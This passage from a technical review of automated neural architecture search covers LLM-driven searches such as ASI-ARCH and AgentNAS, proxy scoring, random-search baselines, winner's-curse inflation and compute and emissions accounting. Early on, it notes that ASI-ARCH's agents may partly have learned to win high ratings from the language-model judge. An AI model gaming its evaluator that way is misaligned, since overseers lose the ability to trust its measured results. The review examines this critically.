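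The fitness combines two measurements with an opinion:

$$\text{Fitness}=\tfrac13\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+\text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}\right].$$

The first two terms measure the improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and test scores. The function σ compresses these improvements so that, once they are large, further gains add little. The third term is a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance, rescaled from 1–10 to 0–1.

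The judge's rating can outweigh the measurements. A candidate that scores 0.7 on both measurements and gets a rating of 5, which converts to 0.44, has a fitness of 0.61. A candidate that scores 0.6 on both and gets a rating of 8, which converts to 0.78, ranks higher, with a fitness of 0.66. After about 900 experiments, further measured gains changed the fitness very little, so the rating had more influence. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage more varied designs, and both the loss and the test scores of the best candidates kept improving. But the ratings also rose throughout the search, and the agents may partly have been learning what earned high ratings.

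The search ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks, which suggests that the test at this size was not very demanding. The team trained about 150 of them at 340 million weights, and 105 beat the human-designed baselines. Xu and colleagues call these designs state of the art, but the term refers only to this comparison. Some of the 105 are close variants that share a name. The number of successful designs grew steadily with the number of experiments, but the best design didn't necessarily improve at the same rate.

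Finally, the team trained five designs with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens (pieces of text) and averaged their accuracy over 14 tests:

| Model | Average accuracy | Difference from DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04% | – |
| Gated DeltaNet (human-designed) | 50.46% | −0.58 |
| Mamba2 (human-designed) | 51.38% | +0.34 |
| Weakest of the five | 51.11% | +0.07 |
| Best of the five | 52.01% | +0.97 |

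The best design's gain was almost three times Mamba2's, but both gains are small, and the results have no error bars. A single test can change the average considerably. Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on one set of yes-or-no questions, which alone lowered its average by almost half a point. On the six tests that played no part in the search, the five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of only 0.29 points. The results for predicting Wikipedia text are more consistent. All five designs did better than all three human-designed models, although one beat Mamba2 by only 0.01.

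The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the new designs used more computing time to get their higher scores. Their advantage could shrink or disappear if all the models had equal computing time.

Xu and colleagues reran the search twice with a different language model, for 120 results each. The best fitness scores were within about 3.5% of each other, so the way fitness improves seems repeatable. However, these short reruns came from the original team and don't test whether the final designs beat DeltaNet. An independent replication would need to train those designs and the baselines several times, with the same amount of compute for each.

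### Why language models repeat familiar designs

A language model tends to propose what was common in its training data. In the comparison by Goldie and colleagues, the language model's best formulas were close relatives of PPO and Adam. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each design idea in ASI-ARCH, and it attributed 51.7% to the research notes, 38.2% to earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thinking. Among the 105 successful designs, the original share was 6.6%. Familiar ideas are therefore often good ones, but a search that uses little else may miss better designs.

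In *LLM-NAS*, Zhu, Zhang and Huang (2025) measured bias in GPT-4.1's proposals during a search for networks that are both accurate and fast. They used a benchmark of 15,625 small architectures with known accuracy and speed on several devices. Given a plain description of the task, GPT-4.1 kept proposing networks from a narrow range of speeds. When the prompt also asked for a variety of speeds and included earlier results, the range widened but still had gaps.

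The remedy divides the search space into six groups, mainly by the number of 3 × 3 convolutions, the slowest common operation. The model has to search each group separately. It also keeps a list of design rules, which it revises after every round. With these changes, the model's architectures covered almost the whole range of speeds.

On one device, the method found a network with 94.37% accuracy that took 4.35 milliseconds per input and another with 89.18% accuracy that took 1.78 milliseconds. LLMatic, an earlier language-model method, had found one with 94.26% accuracy that took 6.80 milliseconds. But PRP-NAS, a conventional search that doesn't use a language model, found a network with the same accuracy and speed as the first, so for high-accuracy networks the remedy only helped the language model match conventional search.

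Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, give the language model less control. Their system collects reusable modules from existing source code and represents each network as a tree of modules and settings. An algorithm chooses the type of change, such as inserting or swapping a module, and the model only fills in the remaining details. The algorithm also chooses whether the prompt relies on the model's knowledge, counteracts it or uses it as little as possible.

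The algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which favours changes that have worked before but keeps trying others. Suppose inserting a module has helped in three of four attempts, and swapping one has not been tried. The algorithm represents its uncertainty about their success rates with the distributions Beta(4, 2) and Beta(1, 1), which have averages of 0.67 and 0.5. It draws a random number from each and makes the change with the higher number. With only these two options, it would choose the untried swap a third of the time.

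Yoshimura and colleagues report improvements of 0.69, 1.83 and 2.68 points over existing methods on three image datasets. They also report that relying less on the language model can lead to better architectures. The comparison with existing methods isn't enough to show this, because many of those methods could only search a fixed space whose best network reaches 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Several had already found networks at or within 0.01 points of that limit, so the new system's gains may come mostly from searching a larger space.

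Giving a model more information about a task can also make it explore less. In most of their AgentNAS tests, Jeong and colleagues described the data to the model, but they withheld the description for seven tasks. When they provided it for one of these, Chesseract, the model skipped its usual comparison of different network types, and the error rose from 31.39% to 35.34%. The rise could be due to chance, because they ran each version only once and the standard deviation between runs on this task is 2.8 points. On two tasks that involve arithmetic with handwritten digits, providing the description reduced the error from 2.42% to 0.88% and from 3.53% to 1.03%.

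### Should an algorithm or an agent run the search?

The main argument for a conventional algorithm is that it can test combinations systematically. A language model tends to treat each proposal as a fresh idea, and its designs stop improving after a while. An algorithm also needs no further calls to the model once the search space exists. In AgentNAS, the first phase accounted for 84% of the language-model fees. Separating the two jobs also lets researchers measure how much each contributes, which is much harder in ASI-ARCH.

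There is also a strong case for agents that plan experiments, because they can use information that a simple algorithm ignores, such as error messages and the reasons a design failed. Most of AgentNAS's success came from its first phase, in which a language model plans its own experiments. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-ARCH produced valid designs in 37.4% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, and lowered the training loss by 6.4% instead of 0.9%. This supports planning, specialist notes and debugging over a simpler language-model loop. It doesn't show that agents search better than regularised evolution would in a well-built space, because OpenEvolve also uses a language model to write its candidates.

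AgentNAS provides the more direct comparison, and its results favour combining a language model with a search algorithm. The language model should design the first network and write the alternatives, and the algorithm should take over when the model stops finding improvements. The benefit of switching is modest and depends on the task, so it makes sense to keep the model's design as a candidate and check that the algorithm's result beats it. A model that keeps finding improvements for longer, or writes better alternatives, would change when switching is worthwhile.

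## Scoring candidates and checking that the search earned the gain

Most architecture searches fully train only a few networks and score the rest with a proxy, such as a much shorter training run. The proxy only has to rank the candidates correctly, even if it doesn't predict their final accuracy. But it sometimes ranks a worse network above a better one, and the winner's score is usually too high because it won partly by luck. Both problems make it hard to tell whether a search found anything that random choice in the same space would have missed.

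### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of candidates at a time. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same candidate first. If there are no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreeing pairs}-\text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose a proxy ranks candidates A, B, C and D as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and full training ranks them as 2, 1, 4 and 3. The order is reversed for two pairs, A–B and C–D, and the same for the other four, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. The share of pairs the proxy puts in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here, compared with an expected half for random guessing.

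Many papers instead report Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For the same four candidates it is 0.6, so a proxy can look much better by Spearman's correlation than by tau. Neither number measures whether the proxy finds the best candidate. In the example, the proxy picks A, which is second best.

### Shorter training and smaller networks

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) estimated how much computation different scoring methods need on CIFAR-10. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed training-free scores on a newer graphics processor (GPU).

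| Scoring method | Cost per architecture | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4 GPU-hours | Luck in a single run |
| Training with early stopping | 19 minutes | Slow starters drop out |
| Supernet | 0.8 minutes | Shared weights suit some candidates better than others |
| Training-free score | 0.01 to 0.7 seconds | The score cannot measure how well the network learns |

The simplest way to reduce computation is to train each candidate for fewer epochs (passes through the data). According to *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020), the rankings from short and full training agree to some extent if the difference in training length is small enough. A large difference can reverse the order. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS, a widely used differentiable search, four times and trained the resulting networks from scratch. After 100 epochs their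 errors were 7.63%, 7.67%, 8.38% and 7.51%. After 600 epochs they were, in the same order, 2.92%, 2.77%, 3.00% and 3.05%, so the network with the lowest error at 100 epochs had the highest at 600. Tau between the two rankings is −0.33. Four networks are too few for a general estimate, and all four had already been selected by a search, which makes them harder to separate than random candidates.

Such reversals happen partly because architectures converge at different speeds. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text for language modelling, four good networks were within 0.2 points of perplexity of each other after 300 epochs but a point apart after 3,600.

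Early accuracy is also partly noise. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space and compared their accuracy at each epoch with their final accuracy. The correlation rose slowly and almost linearly during training. Averaging accuracy over several neighbouring epochs strengthened the correlation without extra training.

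Searches also save time by scoring smaller networks. DARTS searches with a stack of 8 cells and then builds the final network from 20. When Yang, Esperança and Carlucci trained 32 architectures at two different depths, tau between the two rankings was 0.54, and some architectures moved by up to 18 places. They conclude that depth changes the ranking, but their experiment can't separate the effect of depth from luck. Tau was even lower, at 0.48, when they trained 32 architectures twice at the same depth with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and other random choices).

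*Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) deals with the depth problem by making the search network deeper in stages, from 5 to 11 to 17 cells in the published settings. At each stage the method drops the lowest-scoring operations, so the search has fewer options to compare in the deeper networks.

Smaller datasets and smaller images save time in the same way, but only if the designs that do best on the small task also do best on the large one. David So and colleagues found no small task that met this condition well enough to use in their search for the Evolved Transformer.

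### Progressive hurdles

A progressive hurdle trains every candidate briefly and continues only with the best. Li and Talwalkar used a method called ASHA, which trains each candidate for one epoch, then gives the top quarter four times as much training.

Suppose 256 candidates each train for one epoch. Of these, 64 continue to 4 epochs, 16 to 16 epochs, 4 to 64 epochs and 1 to 256 epochs. If each network resumes where it stopped, this takes 1,024 epochs in total. Training all 256 candidates for 256 epochs would take 65,536, or 64 times as many. ASHA doesn't wait for a whole round to finish before promoting a candidate, so that no machine stands idle.

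With the hurdles, most of the training goes to candidates that have already done well, which reduces the damage from a noisy early score among the survivors. But they don't help a network that learns slowly at first, because its training ends if it misses the top quarter after one epoch.

### Supernets

A supernet is one large network that contains many candidate architectures. Candidates that use the same layer in the same position share that layer's weights. Li and Talwalkar's version picks a random architecture for each batch of training data and updates only the weights that architecture uses. After this training, the search scores thousands of random architectures using weights inherited from the supernet, then retrains the best from scratch.

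ENAS, which introduced this kind of sharing, cut the compute needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to about one. Supernets for larger tasks take more compute to train. Zhu and colleagues cite one for ImageNet that took about 10 GPU-days.

The inherited weights are a compromise between all the architectures that use them. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) suggests that a search could overlook the best architectures because they need very different weights from mediocre ones.

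Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested supernet rankings in spaces where they knew the true ranking. One space had 32 recurrent networks. They trained each network separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and compared the resulting ranking with those from ten supernets. Kendall's tau ranged from −0.116 to 0.282 across the supernets and averaged −0.004, which is no better than chance. For image networks they used NAS-Bench-101, a published table of accuracies for 423,624 architectures. Tau fell from 0.441 when cells had three nodes to 0.195 when they had seven. A tau of 0.195 means that about 60% of pairs were in the right order.

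Better training of the supernet can improve these figures. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) reports decent correlations in several search spaces with hundreds of thousands of architectures. But weight sharing rarely improved significantly on random search or regularised evolution, and the spaces with better correlations did not always give better results.

*NATS-Bench* (2020) gives an example of the collapse that Zacharopoulos and colleagues describe in differentiable search. DARTS quickly settled on architectures full of skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged, and these performed poorly on CIFAR-10. Random search with shared weights was robust on all three datasets tested.

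### Learned predictors and scores without training

A learned predictor is a small model that estimates a network's accuracy from its description. After training on some candidates with known accuracy, it can score the rest with almost no computation. Zhu and colleagues used a predictor based on decision trees, with 13 scores that can be computed without training the network as its inputs. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of about 0.90 with true accuracy.

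Predictors have two main weaknesses. First, they usually need new training examples for each search space, and each example takes a full training run. Second, a search looks for the highest predictions, so it tends to find candidates that the predictor scores too high.

Training-free scores examine a network that still has random weights. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* passes a batch of 128 images through the network and records which units are active for each image, which gives every image a binary code. If two images have the codes 1011 and 1001, only one unit responds differently, so the images will probably be hard for the network to tell apart. The score, known as NASWOT, is higher for networks that give different images different codes.

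Such scores vary greatly in quality. *ZAPS* (2026) reports Spearman correlations from −0.27 to 0.78 for 13 of them on CIFAR-10, using NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark of 15,625 architectures. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared 19 existing scores with their own method on the same benchmark. The next table gives some of their results for CIFAR-100. To measure the quality of the final choice, they had each method pick a network from a sample of 3,000 and repeated this five times.

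| Score | Kendall's tau | Accuracy of the chosen network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.552 | 70.73% |
| NASWOT | 0.578 | 68.74% |
| MeCo | 0.720 | 69.42% |
| AZ-NAS | 0.724 | 69.99% |
| CoRA-NAS without training | 0.777 | 71.09% |
| CoRA-NAS with about 1% of full training | 0.810 | 73.32% |
| Best network available | – | 73.37% |

MeCo and AZ-NAS ranked all 15,625 architectures in the table far better than a count of weights did, but the networks chosen with them were no better than those chosen by counting weights. Most of the architectures are easy to tell apart, and a score can have a high tau because it ranks the poor ones correctly.

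CoRA-NAS first averages the rankings from five training-free scores on a logarithmic scale. It then trains 1,000 of the 15,625 architectures for 30 of the usual 200 epochs, extrapolates their learning curves and learns where the first ranking was wrong. This takes about 1% of the training needed to train every architecture in full. It barely changed tau but raised the accuracy of the chosen network by 2.2 points.

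The results also depend on the search space. In a space where candidates differ only in width, counting weights gave a Spearman correlation of 0.824, higher than the 0.747 from the training-free version of CoRA-NAS. The version with training reached 0.894. Both versions did poorly on a set of recurrent language networks. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested their own method and included the architectures they trained in the final correlation, so these figures may slightly overstate its performance. Still, their results support using a training-free score to discard weak candidates and some real training to choose between the strong ones.

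### Why the winner looks better than it is

When a search selects the candidate with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if each measurement is unbiased. Suppose 160 candidates are equally good, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The largest of 160 such errors is on average about 2.67 standard deviations above zero, so the winner will look about 0.8 points better than it is, even though the search found no improvement. This inflation grows with the size of the search, from about 0.46 points with 10 candidates to 0.97 with 1,000.

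Real candidates differ in quality, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. The 214 random architectures from the DARTS space averaged 97.03% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the best reached 97.56%. In the experiment with two seeds, changing the seed shifted accuracy by 0.13 points on average. If the variation between seeds follows a bell curve, a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.12 points, and luck accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance between architectures. About 0.13 points of the winner's 0.53-point lead over the average would then disappear on retraining.

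Retraining the winner from several new seeds shows whether its score depended on lucky starting weights. The winner may also have scored well because it happened to suit the validation images, and only a fresh test set can reveal that. If the accuracy is 97%, the choice of test images alone gives it a standard error of 0.17 percentage points with 10,000 images and 0.54 points with 1,000.

Li and Talwalkar's own results show this kind of inflation. They tried five settings of random search with shared weights on CIFAR-10 and continued with the most promising network, which had an average error of 2.85% over ten seeds. Five more searches with the same settings gave errors from 2.86% to 3.00%, so the first result was the best of the six, which averaged 2.92%. On Penn Treebank, repeating the search gave a perplexity of 56.5, compared with 55.5 the first time. They had also compared the CIFAR-10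 settings by test error, so their final error rates on the same test images may still be slightly too low.

### The critiques of 2019

Early papers on architecture search used weak random baselines. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), which introduced ENAS, trained only one random network from each search space. The random image network had an error of 5.86%, compared with 4.23% for the searched one. The paper concluded that training the controller, the network that proposes architectures, was crucial. But a single random network can be unusually bad, and a real random search would train many and keep the best.

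Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS and used the same search space. They tested it once with early stopping and once with a supernet:

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | GPU-days | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier random-search baseline | 3.29% | 4 | 59.4 | 2 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 9 | 56.4 | 2 |
| Random search with a supernet | 2.85% | 9.7 | 55.5 | 1.25 |
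| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 | 55.9 | 2 |

Early stopping let random search try more than 700 architectures for CIFAR-10 and more than 300 for Penn Treebank, whereas the earlier baseline had trained only 24 and 8. On CIFAR-10, DARTS beat random search with a supernet by 0.07 points, which is within the spread between seeds. On Penn Treebank, random search with a supernet beat DARTS in its first run and lost to it in its second. Scoring candidates without fully training each one therefore explains most of the advantage that DARTS had over the earlier baseline.

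Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences. None provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, and all 12 omitted the random seeds.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a search finds better networks than picking one architecture at random. They ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO, which uses a learned predictor, with ten seeds each, then picked ten random architectures and trained all the networks in the same way. On Penn Treebank, no method did significantly better than random, and NAO did significantly worse. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracies were 96.79% for ENAS, 96.62% for DARTS, 96.86% for NAO and 96.44% for random architectures. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods are no better than random, but their statistical tests show that ENAS and NAO did beat random choice on CIFAR-10, by less than half a percentage point.

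NAS-Bench-101 gave a clearer result because it contains better networks than these methods found. The best architecture that ENAS found in ten searches ranked 96,939th of 423,624. About 77% of the space ranks below that, so its probability of beating all of ten random picks was only 0.77¹⁰, or 7%. For NAO the probability was 62%. When Yu and colleagues trained both methods on the benchmark's true accuracies instead of supernet scores, the probabilities rose to 90% for ENAS and 92% for NAO. The search algorithms could find good networks, but the supernet had ranked the candidates incorrectly.

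Yang, Esperança and Carlucci covered the widest range of methods. They ran eight searches with each of eight methods on five image datasets, and also trained eight random architectures from each method's own search space with that method's own training recipe. Their measure is

$$RI=100\times\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{search}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Measuring the improvement of searched networks relative to random ones removes any advantage that comes from a better search space or training recipe. For example, if searched networks average 97.5% accuracy and random ones 97.0%, the relative improvement is 0.52%.

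Of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, 13 had a negative score and only 7 were above 1%. The progressive version of DARTS was the only method with a positive score on all five datasets. It also limits the number of skip connections, so its growing depth may not be the reason. NSGA-Net, an evolutionary search that trains each candidate separately for 20 epochs, had the highest average improvement, at 0.96%, but was worse than random on CIFAR-10. Eight runs per dataset are too few to rank the methods reliably.

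The training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search did. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci trained eight random DARTS architectures with ten recipes, ranging from plain training to a recipe with longer training, wider networks and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The most elaborate recipe raised accuracy by more than 3 points, while the best improvement from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With that recipe, one of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

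They also replaced the usual operations in the DARTS space with a deliberately poor set, including large 11 × 11 convolutions. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, so most of the accuracy apparently came from the overall arrangement of cells, which people had designed.

### What defenders reply and what has changed

A common reply is that the critics tested the methods in search spaces that left little room for improvement. In the DARTS space, for example, the best of 214 random architectures was only half a point above average. Results from NAS-Bench-101 partly support this reply, since a wider space and accurate scores let ENAS and NAO beat random choice. Real and colleagues had also found that evolution beat random search in a controlled comparison that trained each candidate separately.

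*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) set up a harder test in a series of progressively larger search spaces. Random search could train 15 to 30 architectures, which takes about as much compute as one search with shared weights. All the random architectures had to run within a millisecond of the target latency, and the best one then received the same 360 epochs of final training as the searched network. The best of 15 to 30 random candidates is a much stronger baseline than an average architecture, since it would be about 1.7 to 2 standard deviations above the mean if the measurements were perfect. The test also included a hand-tuned network and one from a search that used much more compute.

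Tabular benchmarks have since greatly reduced the computation needed for fair comparisons. Researchers train every architecture in a fixed space and publish the results, so a simulated search looks up each accuracy instead of training the network. For spaces too large to train completely, surrogate benchmarks use a learned predictor to fill in the missing results. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) combines both kinds, and a simulated search needs only an ordinary processor.

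Researchers can now repeat a search hundreds of times. *ZAPS* runs random search, regularised evolution and three other algorithms with the same number of true evaluations and the same 200 seeds. Yang, Wang and colleagues reran most of the rival methods under one protocol, and failed to reproduce one published AZ-NAS result from the released code.

Many methods now rank NAS-Bench-201 architectures so well that further gains there mean little, and a surrogate benchmark's scores include its predictor's errors. A tabular benchmark can't score a design it doesn't contain, so searches in which a language model writes new code still have to train their candidates. Jeong and colleagues included a random-search control in AgentNAS but ran each comparison only once. Zhang and colleagues compared EVOM with random proposals from the same language model, using the same scoring and final training. They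 report only three final runs, and results from the random proposals varied widely on one of the two tasks.

### Controls to demand

1. **Equal compute.** The budget should include failed trials and the tuning of the search itself. The reported cost of an ENAS search on CIFAR-10 was 0.5 GPU-days, but a later rerun spent eight times as much to reach a similar error. Li and Talwalkar suggest reporting how much more computation random search would need to match the new method.

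2. **Random search in the same space.** It should use the same cheap scoring as the new method and keep its best candidate. Beating the average random architecture is a useful minimum, but it is easier than beating a random search.

3. **The same training recipe.** Every network in the comparison needs the same training length, data augmentation and other techniques. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci recommend reporting results both with and without the extra techniques, so that readers can see what the architecture adds.

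4. **Several seeds.** The whole search needs repeating as well as the final training, because ten training runs of one winner don't show how good the next search would be. If results vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a gain of 0.1 is about 2.2 standard errors with ten runs per method but only 1.2 with three. The final figure should come from test data that played no part in the selection.

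5. **A tuned human-designed baseline.** On Penn Treebank, automated tuning of the training settings improved a standard LSTM from 57.3 to 56.3, the same perplexity that ENAS had reported for its new design. Another human-designed network, an LSTM with a better output layer, reached 54.4 and beat every searched network in Li and Talwalkar's comparison. They expect that the same output layer would also improve their own searched network, so a fair test would give it to both.

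## Counting the compute and deciding whether it pays

Published figures for the cost of a search often cover only part of it. A fuller bill is

$$C_{\text{total}}=n\,c+C_{\text{LM}}+C_{\text{tuning}}+C_{\text{final}}+U\,c_{\text{extra}},$$

where n is the number of candidates, including those that fail, and c is the average cost of scoring one. The other terms are language-model fees, the tuning of the search, the full training of the finalists, and any extra cost at each of the U later uses.

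### What belongs in the bill

AmoebaNet's 20,000 candidates took about 3,150 GPU-days, or 3.8 GPU-hours each. For a learned optimiser, n × c becomes outer steps × unroll length × parallel tasks. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 for 100,000 outer steps, each with 50 inner steps on each of eight parallel tasks. That makes 40 million inner steps, or 80 million if every task runs a pair of opposite perturbations. A single L40S data-centre GPU finished them in 4.5 hours because each step trained only a tiny image classifier.

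Language-model fees can be a modest share of a search's total cost. Jeong and colleagues spent $988 on the 17 main runs of AgentNAS, $220 of it on the language model and the rest on renting GPUs. The fees depended more on the length of the code than on the size of the network. A chess network with about 2 million weights cost $33.69 in fees because its code was long, while a satellite-image network with 67 million weights cost $4.77. Idle hardware cost more than the language model. The eight-GPU machines were rented for about 1,180 hours, or about 9,500 GPU-hours, but the reported GPU time adds up to about 4,600.

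Failed runs can multiply the number of attempts needed to get a working candidate. Gu, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory*, had small language models write image classifiers on a single consumer GPU. With one of these models, 1,519 of 2,000 attempts worked on CIFAR-10, but 13 of 2,000 worked on ImageNette, a dataset of larger photographs. On average, a working candidate took about 1.3 attempts on CIFAR-10 and 154 on ImageNette. A program that crashes at once uses little training time, but the language model still has to write it. Gu and colleagues also tried a much larger model, GLM-5, and stopped it after 100 attempts to save money.

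Tuning is easy to leave out of a compute count, and human designers do a lot of it too. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the logs of every training run for LISA, a language-analysis system designed by people. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours, but developing it took 4,789 runs over six months and 9,998 GPU-days, about 2,000 times as much compute. A comparison is therefore unfair to an automated method if it counts the compute used for the search but not the compute used for human design. Celo2's 4.5 GPU-hours likewise cover only one meta-training run. Moudgil and colleagues also compared about a dozen variants of the method and tuned the learning rate for each on a small language model.

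Some of the results that used the least compute leave out final training. Gu and colleagues' full search took about 18 GPU-hours, but it trained each candidate for only one epoch. Their best reported CIFAR-10 accuracy, 71.5%, was measured after that epoch, so a user would still have to train the network fully. The compute total for AgentNAS does include full training of its finalists.

The last term continues for as long as people use the product. Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long to run as Adam and stores about five numbers per weight, compared with Adam's three. A lighter version, Celo2-base, runs as fast as Adam but performs less well than Celo2. The ASI-ARCH designs also train more slowly than DeltaNet in every later run.

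### Documented costs

| System | Year | Hardware | Processor-days | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's search | 2016 | 800 GPUs | Up to 22,400 | 12,800 architectures |
| AmoebaNet | 2019 | 450 GPUs | 3,150 | One search, 20,000 small networks |
| Evolved Transformer | 2019 | TPU v2 | About 1,360 | One search (outside estimate) |
| VeLO | 2022 | TPUs | About 120,000 | Meta-training |
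| TabPFN | 2025 | 8 consumer GPUs | 112 | Pre-training |
| Disco103 | 2025 | 2,048 TPU cores | 5,120 (core-days) | One discovery run |
| ASI-ARCH | 2025 | GPUs | About 830 | Search and larger tests |
| AgentNAS | 2026 | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.4 to 29 per task | Both searches and full training of finalists |
| Gu and colleagues | 2026 | RTX 4090 | 0.75 | 2,000 attempts, one epoch each |
| ELO | 2026 | H100 | Under 0.3 | Meta-training |
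| Celo2 | 2026 | L40S | 0.19 | Meta-training |

The figure for Zoph and Le comes from Gu and colleagues, and the one for VeLO comes from Moudgil and colleagues, so both are second-hand. The estimate for the Evolved Transformer comes from Strubell and colleagues.

The figures in the table show orders of magnitude, but chips differ in how much computing they do in a day. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives times for training the same large Transformer on eight chips of each of four kinds. Training took 3.5 days on P100 GPUs, 0.81 on TPU v2 chips, 0.44 on TPU v3 and 0.25 on TPU v4, so the same job took between 2 and 28 processor-days, depending on the chip.

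There is no fixed rate for converting hours on one chip to hours on another. According to their specifications, the TPU v2 is 2.4 times as fast as the P100, but it trained the Transformer 4.3 times as fast and the Evolved Transformer 5.2 times as fast. If a paper reports the chip, the hours and the number of training steps, readers can do their own conversion.

### The dispute over the Evolved Transformer's emissions

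The best-known argument about the carbon emissions of architecture search centred on a conversion between chips. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search for the Evolved Transformer emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, almost five times the lifetime emissions of an average car.

They started from the 979 million training steps that So and colleagues had reported, which equal about 3,263 runs of 300,000 steps. They then converted these runs into hours in two ways:

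- **On one TPU v2**, the smaller "Base" Transformer takes 10 hours per run. The search would need about 32,600 TPU-hours, at a price of $44,000 to $147,000.
- **On eight P100 GPUs**, they used 84 hours per run, which is the time for the larger "Big" Transformer. The search would need 274,120 hours on all eight, or 2.2 million GPU-hours, at a price of $0.9 million to $3.2 million.

The carbon estimate used the GPU hours because there was no public figure for the TPU's power consumption.

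Patterson and colleagues, including Evolved Transformer creators So, Le and Liang, had access to Google's records. They put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, which is 88 times lower. Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* attributes a factor of 18.7 to the size of the training runs and a factor of about 5 to the hardware and data centre.

The factor of 18.7 arose because the 2019 estimate assumed the Big Transformer with 32,768 tokens per step, while the search used the Base version with 4,096. The smaller batches account for a factor of 8 and the smaller network for the remaining 2.3. The factor of 5 arose because the 2019 estimate assumed P100 GPUs in an average data centre powered by the average US electricity mix. The search ran on more efficient chips in a Google data centre that used much less energy for cooling and other overheads.

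Strubell replied in an online thread that Google's numbers were "technically more correct", mainly because they relied on proprietary information, and that her own estimate was reasonable given what was public in 2019. A rough calculation supports much of this reply. Patterson and colleagues measured an average power of 221 watts for a TPU v2. At that power, with an overhead of 11% and average US electricity, Strubell and colleagues' 32,600 TPU-hours would have emitted about 3.4 tonnes, close to Google's figure. Their choice of network is harder to justify, because they had already used the Base model in their TPU estimate and could have used it for the GPUs too without inside information.

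The 284-tonne figure is a reasonable guess at the emissions of a search that trains full-size models on older GPUs powered by average US electricity, but nobody ran that search. The 3.2-tonne figure covers one search at one company and leaves out the manufacture of the chips. A group with less efficient hardware would emit more for the same work.

Accounting choices can also change such figures a lot. Patterson and colleagues calculate that moving from the Transformer on P100s to the Evolved Transformer in Google's Iowa data centre cuts a training run's emissions by a factor of 57. Before they deduct Google's clean-energy purchases, the factor is about 9.5.

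Some later papers made a much larger mistake by treating the estimate for the search as the estimate for training the finished model. This was an easy mistake to make because Strubell and colleagues' table listed the search under "Training one model". Patterson (2023) cites claims that training the Evolved Transformer took two million GPU-hours and millions of dollars. Training actually took 120 TPU v2 hours and about $40. By Google Research's figures, the search emitted about 1,300 times as much as one training run, so the number of times people use the result matters a great deal.

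### When a search pays for itself

The break-even rule is

$$\text{uses needed}=\frac{\text{search cost}}{\text{saving per use}}.$$

Suppose a search takes 3,150 GPU-days, as AmoebaNet's did, and the design it finds saves 5% of a training run that would otherwise take 100 GPU-days. Each use saves 5 GPU-days, so the design must be used 630 times to save as much compute as the search took. Now suppose that meta-training an optimiser takes 4.5 GPU-hours, as it did for Celo2, and the optimiser saves 5% of a run of 100 GPU-hours. The first use saves 5 GPU-hours, which is more than meta-training took, provided that the optimiser adds no overhead.

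Per-step overhead can reverse the second result. If the optimiser needs 5% fewer steps but each step takes 1.3 times as long, the run takes 123.5 GPU-hours instead of 100, and the compute used in the search is never recovered, however many times the optimiser is used. The optimiser would have to cut the number of steps by more than 23% to save any time.

Tuning can matter as much. Moudgil and colleagues leave the learning rate to the user and try seven values in most of their tests. A user who already has good settings for Adam might need six extra runs of 95 GPU-hours each to find the right value. The optimiser would then break even after about 115 uses, almost entirely because of the tuning. Users can reduce the compute spent on tuning by using a smaller model, if the best learning rate carries over.

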